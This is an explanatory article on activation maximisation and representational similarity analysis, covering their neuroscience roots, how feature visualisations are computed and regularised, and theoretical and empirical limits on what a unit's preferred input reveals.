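# Activation maximisation and representational similarity analysis as ways of finding out what deep networks represent

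## What is a unit, and what would it mean for it to represent something?

Activation maximisation and representational similarity analysis (RSA) are two methods for studying deep neural networks, the layered programs behind most current systems that recognise images or handle language. Activation maximisation searches for the input that makes one chosen part of a network respond as strongly as possible. RSA measures the distances between a network's responses to many different inputs, then compares them with the distances expected if the network tracked some property of the world, such as shape. Researchers use the results of both methods to say that part of a network "represents" edges, faces, or the difference between living and non-living things.

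Statements about what a network represents can mean different things. One researcher may mean only a statistical relationship between the network and its inputs, while another may claim to have found a cause of the network's behaviour. To tell these claims apart, we need terms for describing networks and for the different senses of "represent".

### Units, layers and activation space

A neural network consists of units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, and connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's output affects the next. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection, adds the products and a constant called its bias, and passes the total through a fixed function. The result is the unit's activation. Suppose a unit receives the numbers 1 and 3 over connections with weights 2 and −0.5, and has a bias of 1.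 The total is 2 − 1.5 + 1 = 1.5. A common choice of function turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the activation here is 1.5.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced activation maximisation in the technical report *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They used a different function, the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−a)), which squeezes any total a into the range between 0 and 1. By "activation" they meant the total before squeezing, whereas other researchers often mean the number after it. The choice makes no difference for their purpose, because the sigmoid always rises with the total, so any input that maximises one also maximises the other.

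Units are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the input, which for an image is the brightness of its pixels, and each later layer receives the activations of the layer before. The last layer gives the output, for example one number for each category of object. A "deep" network has many layers in between. In *The physics of representation*, the neuroscientist Poldrack (2020) characterises a network by its architecture, an objective function that scores how well it does its task, and a learning rule that changes the weights to raise the score. Activation maximisation and RSA are both normally applied after training, with the weights held fixed, so a unit's activation depends only on the input.

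In convolutional networks, the kind researchers have used most in this work, a layer applies the same small set of weights at every position of an image, producing a grid of numbers called a channel. Researchers can reduce the channel to a single number, for instance by averaging over the grid. "Unit" covers both a single artificial neuron and a channel reduced in this way. Usage in the literature is loose, and Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, treat "neuron", "cell", "unit" and "feature" as interchangeable.

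A whole layer produces a list of activations for each input, and we can treat this list as the coordinates of a point. These points lie in the layer's activation space, which has one axis per unit. If a layer has two units, its activation space is a plane. One layer of CaffeNet, the image classifier on which Nguyen and colleagues demonstrate their methods, has 4,096 units, so each picture becomes a point in 4,096-dimensional space. The distance between two points is as easy to compute there as on a plane, even though nobody can picture the space.

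A unit's tuning is the way its activation varies across inputs. DiMattina and Zhang (2013), in *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience*, write a neuron's response as a function r = f(x), where x lists the properties of the stimulus. Tuning in this sense is all of f, not just its maximum. The function may have a single peak, or it may have a ridge, where a line of different stimuli drives the neuron equally hard because it is sensitive to one property of the stimulus but not to another.

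### Where the two methods come from

Both methods grew out of work on brains. Activation maximisation is modelled on the search for the stimulus that makes a nerve cell fire most. The classic example comes from Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex*. They shone spots and slits of light on the retinas of anaesthetised cats while an electrode recorded the firing of single cells in the visual cortex. Out of several hundred cells, they studied forty-five thoroughly, for two to nine hours each.

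One of these cells fired weakly when a round spot one degree across fell on the centre of its patch of the retina. A spot eight degrees across, which covered the whole patch, had no effect. A vertical slit, one degree by eight, drove the cell strongly, but the same slit turned horizontally did nothing. As Hubel and Wiesel rotated the slit towards the vertical, the cell began to respond, and its response rose quickly to a maximum. They explained this by the layout of the patch, which had a tall central strip where light excited the cell and regions on either side where light inhibited it. A vertical slit lit only the central strip, while a horizontal one lit a little of the strip and much more of the inhibitory regions.

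When a cell responded too weakly for Hubel and Wiesel to map its patch with small spots of light, they varied the light's size, shape and orientation until they got a clear response. Chance played a part in this line of research from the beginning. According to the history *The life of the cortical column*, they had spent hours in 1958 recording from one unresponsive cell when the cell suddenly "went off like a machine gun" as they slid a black dot into the instrument. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, describe the traditional way of finding effective stimuli as a mixture of intuition, earlier results and luck.

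The obvious improvement was to automate the search. DiMattina and Zhang describe early work on the frog visual system in which a computer repeatedly made small random changes to the stimulus, checked which ones went along with faster firing, and adjusted the stimulus accordingly. Mathematically, the task was to find the stimulus x that maximises the response f(x). Erhan and colleagues took on the same task for artificial units, and compared their approach and its limitations with neuroscientists' analysis of individual neurons. Artificial networks make the search easier because one can calculate which change to the input will raise the activation instead of finding it by trial and error. Xiao and Kreiman's XDream has since adapted activation maximisation to living cells in the visual cortex of macaques.

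RSA grew out of dissatisfaction with studying cells one at a time. Many neuroscientists hold that a brain region carries information in the pattern of activity across its whole population of cells. In *Representational geometry*, Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) treat each pattern as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, as above for a layer, and take the arrangement of the points to define the nature of the representation. They cite a study of early visual areas by Hegdé and Van Essen, in which the population patterns for symbols and textures clustered by complexity in V2 and V4 but not in V1. This difference between areas was clearer in the population patterns than in measures of single-cell selectivity. The review *Representational maps in the brain* also traces RSA to older psychological studies that matched similarities among stimuli with similarities among the mind's representations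 of them.

Comparing distances became a method because of a practical problem. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, wanted to test computer models against measured brain activity. Doing this directly requires knowing which unit of the model corresponds to which recorded cell or voxel (the smallest block of tissue that a brain scan distinguishes), and usually nobody knows. Comparing distances avoids the problem because the distance between the responses to a cat and to a chair is one number for the model and one for the brain, however many units or cells are involved. The classic application, according to Poldrack, compared the inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area, in humans and macaques. The human data came from scans and the monkey data from electrodes, yet the images clustered in much the same way in both species, with living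 things separate from non-living things.

### Vehicle, content and three separate claims

According to Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019), the reason to speak of representation, and not just of cells firing and units activating, is that the concept links what happens inside a brain to the world outside it, and so lets us say what the brain is doing. They also report a proposal to drop the word and study the brain as a dynamical system. Kriegeskorte and Kievit concede that if neuroscientists could predict every neuron's response as well as behaviour, they might not need the concept.

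A representation has a vehicle, the internal state that does the representing, and a content, which is what that state is about. In a road map, the vehicle is ink on paper and the content is a region with its roads. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, a survey of neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers, use "vehicles" for the brain substrates that represent stimuli and leave open whether these are single neurons or populations. Activation maximisation treats the activation of one unit as the vehicle, while RSA treats a layer's whole pattern of activations as the vehicle.

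Identifying the vehicle of a representation does not establish what it represents. Poldrack's example is the primary visual cortex, V1, which becomes strongly active when someone looks at a photograph of a landscape on a computer screen. From that observation alone, one could call V1 a detector of images on screens, landscapes, complicated visual stimuli, or simple edges and patches of colour. The only way to decide between these descriptions is to vary the ingredients of the stimulus separately, which is roughly what Hubel and Wiesel did.

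Researchers face this problem too. In 1997 Kanwisher and colleagues proposed that a region on the underside of the brain specialises in faces, because faces activated it more than other objects did. Gauthier and colleagues then found that it also became active in car experts looking at cars and in bird-watchers looking at birds. They suggested that it handles expert recognition of any kind, including that of faces, on which almost everyone is an expert. That dispute was about content, but in 2001 Haxby and colleagues in effect raised a question about the vehicle. They showed that the fine pattern of activity inside the region also distinguishes cats, scissors and chairs, which one would miss by measuring only the region's overall activity.

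Even when a researcher has named both vehicle and content, "this state represents that property" can mean that the state varies with the property, that the network uses that variation, or that the state is about the property. Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021) treat these as separate requirements in *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience*, and object that neuroscientists commonly establish the first and then write as though they had established all three.

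Covariation is the easiest to show, because one only has to present inputs, record the state and compute a correlation. But Baker and colleagues note that any neural process is sure to correspond statistically to all sorts of things that it does not represent. *What are we talking about?*, a joint essay in The Transmitter by a group that includes neuroscientists and philosophers, mentions recent studies in which activity across the brain, even in early sensory areas, correlates with an animal's current actions and choices. A correlation cannot show whether this activity contributes to the animal's decision or merely accompanies it.

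To say that the network uses the variation is to make a causal claim, that the differences in its internal state that go with the property affect the output. Direct evidence for this comes from changing the internal state and observing what happens to the output. In animals, researchers do this with lesions, electrical stimulation or optogenetics, which controls cells with light. Baker and colleagues judge that most experiments in systems neuroscience do not provide this kind of evidence. They also warn that a causal effect may prove less than it seems to. A group of cells might only relay signals that lead to the behaviour, without representing anything in particular. Two groups might also carry the same information in parallel, each sufficient for the behaviour, in which case there is little reason to call either one *the* representation. In 2021 they made this last point a separate requirement,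 but the published version, *Three aspects of representation in neuroscience* (Baker, Lansdell and Kording, 2022), lists only correlation, causal role and purpose.

Purpose comes in because a state that is *about* something can be wrong about it. A map that puts a town's bridge in the wrong place is a bad map of that town, not a perfect map of some other one. Neither correlation nor causation provides a standard for being wrong. Many animals flee when a dark shape looms over them, and they have nerve cells whose firing goes with the looming and sets off the flight, so covariation and use are both present. But the cells could be about looming shapes or about danger. Firing at the shadow of a passing cloud is a mistake if they are about danger, but correct if they are about looming shapes, even though the animal fled unnecessarily. Recording more of the same responses will not decide between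 the two. Baker and colleagues would look to what the response is for, in the animal's evolutionary history or in its present goals; other philosophers settle the matter differently.

Activation maximisation and RSA both examine how activations vary with inputs, so they give direct evidence only of covariation. Showing that the network uses a unit's activation, or that the activation is about something, takes further evidence or argument. These three claims are hard to distinguish in a large network because so many units vary with so many things at once.

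### A made-up layer

In an invented example, a layer has two units, A and B, and receives four inputs: a red square, a blue square, a red circle and a blue circle. Unit A has an activation of 1 for squares and 0 for circles, whatever their colour. Unit B has an activation of 3 for red inputs and 0 for blue ones, whatever their shape. The rest of the network outputs "square" if A's activation is above 0.5 and "circle" otherwise. Unit B has no connection to the output.

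| Input | Activation of unit A | Activation of unit B | Output of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 1 | 3 | "square" |
| Blue square | 1 | 0 | "square" |
| Red circle | 0 | 3 | "circle" |
| Blue circle | 0 | 0 | "circle" |

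## How does activation maximisation find the input a unit prefers?

In the made-up layer, a reader can find the input that activates a unit most by looking down its column. A real image classifier has far too many possible inputs for a computer to list or try them all. For example, the network that Yosinski, Clune and colleagues studied in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) takes colour images of 227 by 227 pixels, so each input is 154,587 numbers. Activation maximisation instead starts from one image and changes it in small steps to increase the unit's activation.

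### The search, step by step

Write x for the input and f(x) for the activation of the chosen unit, with the weights fixed. Researchers look for the x that makes

f(x) − R(x)

as large as possible. R(x) is a penalty, a number that grows as the input becomes less acceptable, for example because some pixels are extremely bright. The input that the search returns is the unit's preferred input. In a vision network this is an image, known as a feature visualisation.

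The search relies on the gradient, written ∇. This is a list with one entry for each number in the input, and each entry gives the rate at which the quantity rises when that number increases slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, also works here. In training it shows how to change the weights for given inputs, whereas here it shows how to change the input for given weights. The search then runs as follows:

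1. Choose a starting input, such as random noise or a uniform grey image.
2. Compute the gradient of f(x) − R(x) at the current input.
3. Multiply the gradient by a small number, the step size η, and add the result to the input: x ← x + η(∇f(x) − ∇R(x)).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the activation stops rising, passes a chosen threshold, or a set number of steps has gone by.

For example, a unit might have two inputs with weights 3 and 4, and its activation might be the weighted sum f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂. The penalty is half the squared length of the input, R(x) = ½(x₁² + x₂²), and the step size is 0.5. The gradient of f is (3, 4) everywhere, and the gradient of R at x is x. Each step therefore adds 0.5 × ((3, 4) − x), which moves the input half the remaining distance to (3, 4).

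| Step | Input x | Activation f(x) | Penalty R(x) | f(x) − R(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1.5, 2) | 12.5 | 3.13 | 9.38 |
| 2 | (2.25, 3) | 18.75 | 7.03 | 11.72 |
| 3 | (2.625, 3.5) | 21.88 | 9.57 | 12.30 |
| Limit | (3, 4) | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

Without the penalty, every step would add (1.5, 2) to the input and raise the activation by 12.5, without limit. Doubling the penalty would halve the preferred input to (1.5, 2). The penalty therefore determines the length of the preferred input, while its direction comes from the weights. The step size also matters, because with a step size of 2 the input would alternate between (0, 0) and (6, 8) and never settle.

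Erhan and colleagues instead fixed the input's length, rescaling it after each step to the average length of the examples in their dataset. For a first-layer unit, the resulting input is again proportional to the unit's weights, so one could have read it directly from them. The method becomes useful in deeper layers, where no weights connect a unit directly to the pixels.

A unit's activation f(x) can have many peaks, and gradient ascent climbs only to a nearby one. Erhan and colleagues tested how much this matters on small networks, some trained on 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and others on 12 by 12 pixel patches of natural images. They ran the search from nine random starting images for each unit and were surprised that most runs led to roughly the same pattern, even in the third layer. This agreement does not prove that a unit has only one peak. Nguyen and colleagues report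 that different random starts often end in similar images even though a unit may respond to several distinct kinds of image. The search can reach the other kinds by starting from the average of a cluster of similar photographs, or by synthesising several images together with an added term in the objective that grows as they become less alike.

For an output unit, researchers must also choose whether to maximise the class's score or its probability. A classifier computes a score S for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by dividing e^S for each class by the sum of e^S over all classes. A class's probability can therefore rise because other classes' scores fall. If there are two classes and both score 2, each has a probability of 0.5. Lowering the second score to 0 raises the first probability to 0.88 without changing the first score. For this reason Simonyan,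 Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, maximised the score. They also tried maximising the probability and got less distinct images. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, found the same, but suspected that the softmax might be harder to optimise through.

Maximising a class's score can produce an image that also activates the units for similar classes. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image synthesised for the class "hartebeest" is likely to activate the "impala" unit as well, possibly even more strongly, because the two antelopes look alike. Someone who wants to know what distinguishes a unit from those for similar classes therefore has a reason to maximise the probability instead.

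### Why an unconstrained search ends in noise

In a deep vision network, searching without a penalty usually finds an input that strongly activates the unit but that a person wouldn't recognise. Nguyen and colleagues show an example in which they maximise the "bell pepper" output of the classifier CaffeNet from a random starting image. The network classifies the result as a bell pepper, but to a person it looks like coloured static. When the search starts from a photograph of a school bus, a change too small for a person to notice can make the network classify it as an ostrich. Such inputs are called adversarial examples.

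Part of the explanation is the number of pixels. Suppose, with invented figures, that changing any one of the 154,587 numbers by 1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, changes the activation by 0.01. If these effects add up, changing every number by 1 in whichever direction increases the activation raises it by about 1,546, and the picture looks the same. Yosinski and colleagues cite work that explains the abundance of strange, highly activating images this way, arguing that networks behave almost like the linear unit above when the input changes only slightly.

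This does not explain why the patterns are so "high-frequency", meaning that brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next. Olah and colleagues attribute much of this to two common operations in convolutional networks. Strided convolution moves a filter across the image several pixels at a time, and pooling summarises each small block of activations as one number. Backpropagation through either operation creates a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, which the search then adds to the image.

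Yosinski and colleagues tentatively offer another hypothesis. Some channels in the first layer of their network respond to coarse edges and others to fine ones. The five coarsest had an average activation of 90, while the five finest averaged 5.4. A second-layer unit that uses both probably needs larger weights on its connections from the fine channels. Backpropagation multiplies by the same weights, so the gradient would then change fine detail more than coarse.

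The noisy image makes f(x) high, as the search required, but it is unlike anything in the network's training data, so we can learn little from it about how the unit behaves on photographs. Most later work on the method has been an attempt to keep the search among plausible images using an image prior, an assumption about what images normally look like.

### From simple penalties to image generators

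Simonyan and colleagues used the simplest prior, a penalty on the squared length of the image. As far as they knew, they were the first to apply the method to a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They started the search from an image of zeros and added the average training image to the result. The class was just about recognisable in the final images, usually as several overlapping fragments of the object.

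A penalty on length limits extreme pixel values but doesn't prevent fine-grained noise. For example, the rows of pixels (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1) both have a squared length of 2, so they receive the same penalty. Total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, is 3 for the first row and 1 for the second. A penalty on total variation therefore favours the smoother row.

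Yosinski and colleagues got a similar effect by blurring the image slightly every few steps. They combined blurring with a decay of all pixel values towards zero and two kinds of clipping, which set a pixel to zero if it was faint or contributed little to the activation. Clipping leaves the main object on an empty background. Without it, every pixel would drift towards whatever pattern raised the activation a little. To set the strengths of these operations, they tried 300 random combinations, looked at the images and kept four. The one they liked best used blurring, a very weak decay and no clipping. Tuning the operations this way made the images much easier to recognise, but human judgement of what looked right helped to shape them. Blurring also removes real edges along with the noise.

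Random shifts are another way to reduce the noise. Before each step, the program moves the image by a few pixels in a random direction, and often rotates or rescales it slightly. The search then favours images that still activate the unit after these changes. Moving the image by one pixel hardly changes a broad shape such as an ear, but it swaps the dark and light squares of a fine checkerboard. If the checkerboard raised the activation before the move, the reversed version may lower it by as much.

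Olah and colleagues combined random shifts with a search in frequency space. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, from broad gradations of brightness to ripples one pixel wide, and the search can adjust the strength of each wave instead of each pixel. With suitable scaling, this changes the path of the search without changing the set of possible images. Suppose the strength x of a wave is s times the number z that the search adjusts. The gradient with respect to z is then s times the gradient with respect to x, and any change in z changes x by s times as much. A step therefore changes x by s² times as much as it would if the search adjusted x directly. If s is 10 for a broad wave and 1 for a fine ripple, the same gradient with respect to x changes the broad wave's strength by a hundred times as much.

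Olah and colleagues scaled the frequencies, which differ greatly in strength in natural images, so that all start on an equal footing. Fine detail can still form if the gradient consistently pushes towards it, an advantage over blurring. They could not tell whether working in frequency space merely sped up the optimisation or led to different maxima. Their standard recipe ran for 2,560 steps, each of which shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to five degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

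All of these priors concern local texture. Nguyen and colleagues observe that an image for "bell pepper" may still contain pieces of pepper scattered across it, and ask whether the network ever learned the shape of a whole pepper or only its shiny skin. In 2016, Nguyen and several co-authors introduced a stronger prior, a second network G that generates a picture from a code h, which is a list of 4,096 numbers. They trained G to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activations of a 4,096-unit layer of CaffeNet, and to make the results look realistic. The search then adjusts h to maximise f(G(h)), so it can only find pictures that G can draw.

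The pictures had natural colours and usually showed one coherent object. But a generator that has learned to draw whole peppers may supply the shape even if the unit responds only to shiny green skin, so the question about the pepper remains open. Olah and colleagues raise the same concern about learned priors in general, that it may be unclear which parts of the image come from the network under study and which from the prior. The problem remains with today's much better generators. *DEXTER* (2025), for example, uses the image generator Stable Diffusion and searches over its text prompt.

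### Vision transformers and current methods

The 2017 method suited the convolutional networks of its time, but many image classifiers are now vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and mixes information between all the patches in every layer. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found that search in frequency space fails on such networks however many random transformations one adds. They synthesised images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes on a vision transformer and measured the average strength of each frequency. High frequencies, which appear as fine ripples, were far stronger than in photographs, an excess they had not seen in older networks.

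An image can be described as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its crests fall). MACO, a method developed by Fel and colleagues, fixes each magnitude at its average over natural photographs and searches only over the phases. They chose to vary phase because people recognise objects mainly by it. To test whether the images reflected more than a quirk of one network, they ran six other classifiers on them. Of the images made on a standard vision transformer, these classifiers assigned between 48 and 84 per cent to the intended class, compared with between 25 and 62 per cent for the older search in frequency space.

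Fel and colleagues also measured how much making images plausible lowers the class score. On another transformer, FlexiViT, MACO's images reached an average score of 5.1. Removing the random cropping and noise raised the score to 11.7 but made the images less natural. The older method showed the same pattern, with its score rising from 3.2 to 12.4 without its random transformations. A recognisable feature visualisation therefore usually falls well short of the maximum activation, and the researcher decides how much activation to give up for a plausible image.

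Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, match the activations of reference images instead of maximising a unit's activation. For an output unit, the reference images are photographs of its class, and for a unit inside the network, they are the image patches that activate it most. The method adjusts the synthetic image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of the reference images. For each channel, it sorts both sets of activations and reduces the differences between values of the same rank. A pattern that repeats across the whole picture fails to match because it produces too many high activations. For inner units, the method also weights each activation by how much it contributes to the unit, so that grass in the background of bird photographs does not end up in the image for a beak.

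They compared the methods on several networks, using two tests of whether an image shows its class. In the first, the network under study classified the image. In the second, CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures with text, chose the class. These are the results for the large vision transformer ViT-L-16:

| Images | Correct according to ViT-L-16 | Correct according to CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Search in frequency space | 25.3% | 1.7% |
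| MACO | 44.3% | 3.9% |
| VITAL | 99.8% | 68.2% |
| Real photographs | (chosen because correct) | 64.8% |

The gap is large, and the 58 participants in VITAL's user study also preferred its images. But VITAL uses photographs of the class that CLIP must name, whereas MACO uses only the average frequencies of photographs in general, so we would expect VITAL to do well on this test. Its success is better evidence that its images are recognisable than that they contain what the unit responds to most.

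Others still use plain search in frequency space on transformers. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) applied it for 1,000 steps to three convolutional networks and the transformer ViT-B/16. For the class "ladybug", all four networks produced red and black spotted patterns, although the transformer's were more diffuse. Zhu and Cangelosi also visualised units inside the transformer. They treated one position in every patch's list of numbers as a channel and combined its values over all patches. Fine dots and stripes dominated the images for the first two layers, and by the fifth layer the images were complex and organised across the whole picture. These results seem to conflict with the finding that the method fails on transformers, but Zhu and Cangelosi judged their images by eye, and another researcher might see noise where they saw a ladybug.

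Diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise over many steps, pose a further difficulty. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, adapted activation maximisation to Stable Diffusion and found that the classic remedies, penalties and random transformations, were not enough on their own. For every channel they tried, the search collapsed into noise unless it started from a picture that the model had produced with that channel turned up. Even with such a start, most images for single channels were hard to interpret, and searches for features learned by a second network gave clearer images. The single-channel searches still easily raised the activation. One channel that normally ranged between 3 and 5 reached 14.3 on an image that mixed scraps of fur, eyes and paws.

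### Collecting real inputs instead

A much simpler technique avoids noise by passing a large set of existing images through the network, recording the unit's activation for each, and looking at the few images that activate it most, commonly nine. Erhan and colleagues started from this idea, then pointed out that researchers need not limit their search to existing images.

The objections to selecting the dataset images that most activate a unit still stand. It is unclear how many images to keep, or how to work out what they have in common. A photograph also contains many things at once. If a unit responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, Nguyen and colleagues note, it could be responding to either, and the dataset may contain no image that shows which. Synthesis can separate the two, because the search favours adding a branch only if it raises the activation. A strong learned prior partly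 removes this advantage, since a generator trained on photographs may add the branch simply because birds and branches often appear together in them.

Researchers can also narrow down which part of a real image activates a unit. The method in *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) enlarges a channel's grid of activations to the size of the picture, finds the largest region of high activation, crops the picture to it and darkens the rest. Whole images can be even less informative for vision transformers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that features in early layers are often active in only a few patches of an image, sometimes just one, so a viewer learns almost nothing from the whole picture. Its method therefore collects the most activating patches instead of the most activating images. Cropping shows where the activation is high, but a patch can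 still contain several properties that might have caused it, such as a colour and a texture.

Looking at only the top few images can also hide part of a unit's tuning. Yosinski and colleagues describe a channel whose nine most activating images all showed dog faces. When they pointed a webcam at a patterned blanket, the same channel responded to the flowers on it. Their synthesised images partly showed the flowers, which did not appear in the top nine. Unlike with synthesis, researchers can sample real images from the whole range of activations to see what drives the unit moderately or not at all. Olah and colleagues did this to check a guess, based on several synthesised images, that one unit responded more to the texture of dog fur than to dogs' heads. The real images broadly supported the guess, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled fur.

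### Preferred images for living neurons

Experiments on animals test whether synthesised images also work on cells that nobody designed. Nobody can backpropagate through a brain, so experimenters need either a search without gradients or a model of the cell. In 2019, Walker, Bashivan and Ponce, each with colleagues, published experiments that used synthesised images to drive real neurons.

An image synthesised on a model of the cell might activate the model because of a flaw in it, just as noise can activate a classifier through its many small sensitivities, and have no effect on the real neuron. If the neuron does respond, that is good evidence that the search has found something about the cell itself. It does not show that the image is the best possible one, because no experimenter can test every possible image.

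## How much does a preferred input tell us about a unit?

If a search finds the input that activates a unit more than any other, we know the peak of the unit's tuning, but a function's maximum does not determine its other values. For example, suppose two units each receive a single number x between 0 and 1. The first unit's activation is x, and the second's is x to the tenth power.

| Input x | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
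|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unit, x | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Second unit, x¹⁰ | 0 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 1 |

Activation maximisation returns the same preferred input, x = 1, for both units, and both are least active at x = 0. If x measured how closely a picture resembles a dog's face, the first unit would respond in proportion to the resemblance, while the second would stay almost silent until the resemblance was nearly perfect. We could reasonably call only the second unit a detector of dogs' faces. The difference shows up only in the tuning curve, the graph of a unit's activation against some property of the input.

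Erhan and colleagues hoped that the pattern that activates a unit most would give a first approximation to what the unit does. Olah and colleagues went further and claimed that optimisation separates the causes of a unit's behaviour from things that merely correlate with those causes. The more two units with the same preferred input can differ, the less that input can support such claims.

### What a maximum leaves open

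Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, answer this with a set of theorems. They assume that a unit's activation f(x) and every number in the input x lie between 0 and 1. They also assume a perfect search, which returns an input with the highest possible activation, an input with the lowest, and both activations. A "decoder" then uses these four items to predict f(x) for every other input. The decoder can be any rule, including a person's judgement.

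The decoder's task has three versions. It might have to predict f(x) exactly, predict it to within a chosen error, or only tell whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Without looking at the images, the decoder can always guess the middle of the unit's range. If the activations run from 0 to 1, a guess of 0.5 for every input is never wrong by more than 0.5. A feature visualisation is informative in this sense only if it allows a better guarantee.

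For neural networks in general it does not. The proof takes any maximum and minimum and constructs two functions that share them but disagree strongly in between. In the simplest case there is one input, with the minimum at x = 0 and the maximum at x = 1:

- f₁ stays at 0 until x = 0.5, then rises in a straight line to 1.
- f₂ rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 by x = 0.5, then stays at 1.

The decoder receives the same four items for both functions, so it must make the same prediction for both. At x = 0.5 the true activations are 0 and 1, so any prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the functions. The decoder also gives the wrong answer for one of them about which extreme is closer. Repeated searches could reveal that f₂ has many maxima, but tilting the flat stretches very slightly would leave each function with one maximum and one minimum, and would hardly change the argument.

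Both functions are easy for a network to compute. A single unit that turns negative totals into zero computes f₁ if it has a weight of 2 and a bias of −1, and two units that do this are enough for f₂. Knowing that the function never falls as x increases, or that it consists of straight pieces, doesn't distinguish f₁ from f₂, because both have these properties. Nor does knowing that the network was trained to minimise its average error, since for each function one can construct training data that it fits best.

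Stronger assumptions help less than one might expect. A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. Both x and x¹⁰ are convex, yet they differ by 0.69 at x = 0.8, so any single prediction there is wrong by about 0.35 or more for at least one of them. We could also assume a limit on how fast the activation can change with x. If the limit is 1 and the activation rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, it must follow a straight line, so we know its value everywhere in between. But a limit of 2 allows both f₁ and f₂, and the decoder again does no better than the blind guess. The adversarial examples described earlier suggest that real classifiers are far from satisfying a low limit.

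Only constant functions and straight-line functions of a single number pass all three versions of the task without further conditions. Straight-line functions of two numbers can fail. For example, x₁ and 1 − x₂ both have a minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and a maximum of 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first is 1 and the second is 0. This failure depends on the search having no penalty. In the earlier example of a unit with weights 3 and 4, the penalty made the preferred input equal to the weights, and the weights are enough to predict every response. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty could make linear functions predictable in this way, but units deep inside a network are not linear.

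The theorems show that for almost any function there is another with the same visualisation that the decoder gets wrong, but not that training often produces such functions. Geirhos and colleagues leave that question open, though they note that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn. The theorems also require accurate predictions for every possible input, most of which would look like static to a person, whereas a researcher may only want to predict responses to photographs.

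A successful prediction of a unit's responses to other inputs must draw on something besides the preferred input, such as knowledge of how trained networks usually behave. Adding more examples doesn't remove this dependence, since two simple functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still differ close to them. In practice, someone with access to a network can also alter it so that its visualisations change while its behaviour on natural images stays almost the same.

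### Comparing visualisations with photographs, layer by layer

Visualisations might still be reliable in networks that nobody has altered. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on Inception-V1, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet. They reasoned that if a visualisation of the "cat" unit explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They used output units because each has a known class, whereas units inside the network do not.

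They picked ten classes at random and made ten visualisations for each with the method of Olah and colleagues. The photographs came from ImageNet's validation set, excluding those the network misclassified. They compared two images at a time in each layer using Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks each image's activations from lowest to highest and measures how well the two rankings agree. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. Comparing every pair would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so they used a sample.

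A raw correlation is hard to interpret, because any two images share some activity in a given layer. They therefore set up a scale for each layer from two kinds of pair. The average correlation between photographs of the same class counts as 1, and the average between photographs of different classes counts as 0. If s is the average correlation between visualisations and photographs of the same class, its position on the scale is

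(s − s_different) / (s_same − s_different).

Suppose that, in some layer, photographs of the same class have a correlation of 0.5, photographs of different classes 0.3, and visualisations and photographs 0.32. The score is then (0.32 − 0.3) / (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1.

The scores were close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers, where a visualisation for "cat" had about as little in common with photographs of cats as photographs of pizzas or aeroplanes did. They rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. The low scores continued into layers whose units, according to Olah and colleagues, respond to parts of objects. Low scores in the earliest layers alone would not matter much, since a synthetic image can differ from a photograph in colour and texture and still show the right object.

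Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the visualisations scored badly just because they are unlike anything the network was trained on. They repeated the comparison with NINCO, a collection of photographs of things that are not among ImageNet's classes. Except in the last few layers, two photographs of the same unfamiliar kind of thing still activated the network far more similarly than a visualisation and a photograph of its class did. Ordinary unfamiliarity is therefore not enough to explain the result, although visualisations may be much stranger to the network than any photograph.

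Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. That is a strong conclusion to draw from ten classes in one network and one way of making the images. They also compare activations across whole layers, including many units that may contribute little to the class in question. A visualisation and a photograph could agree on the few activations that lead to the output "cat" and still get a low similarity score because they differ on most others. The result does show that we cannot assume the network processes the two in the same way.

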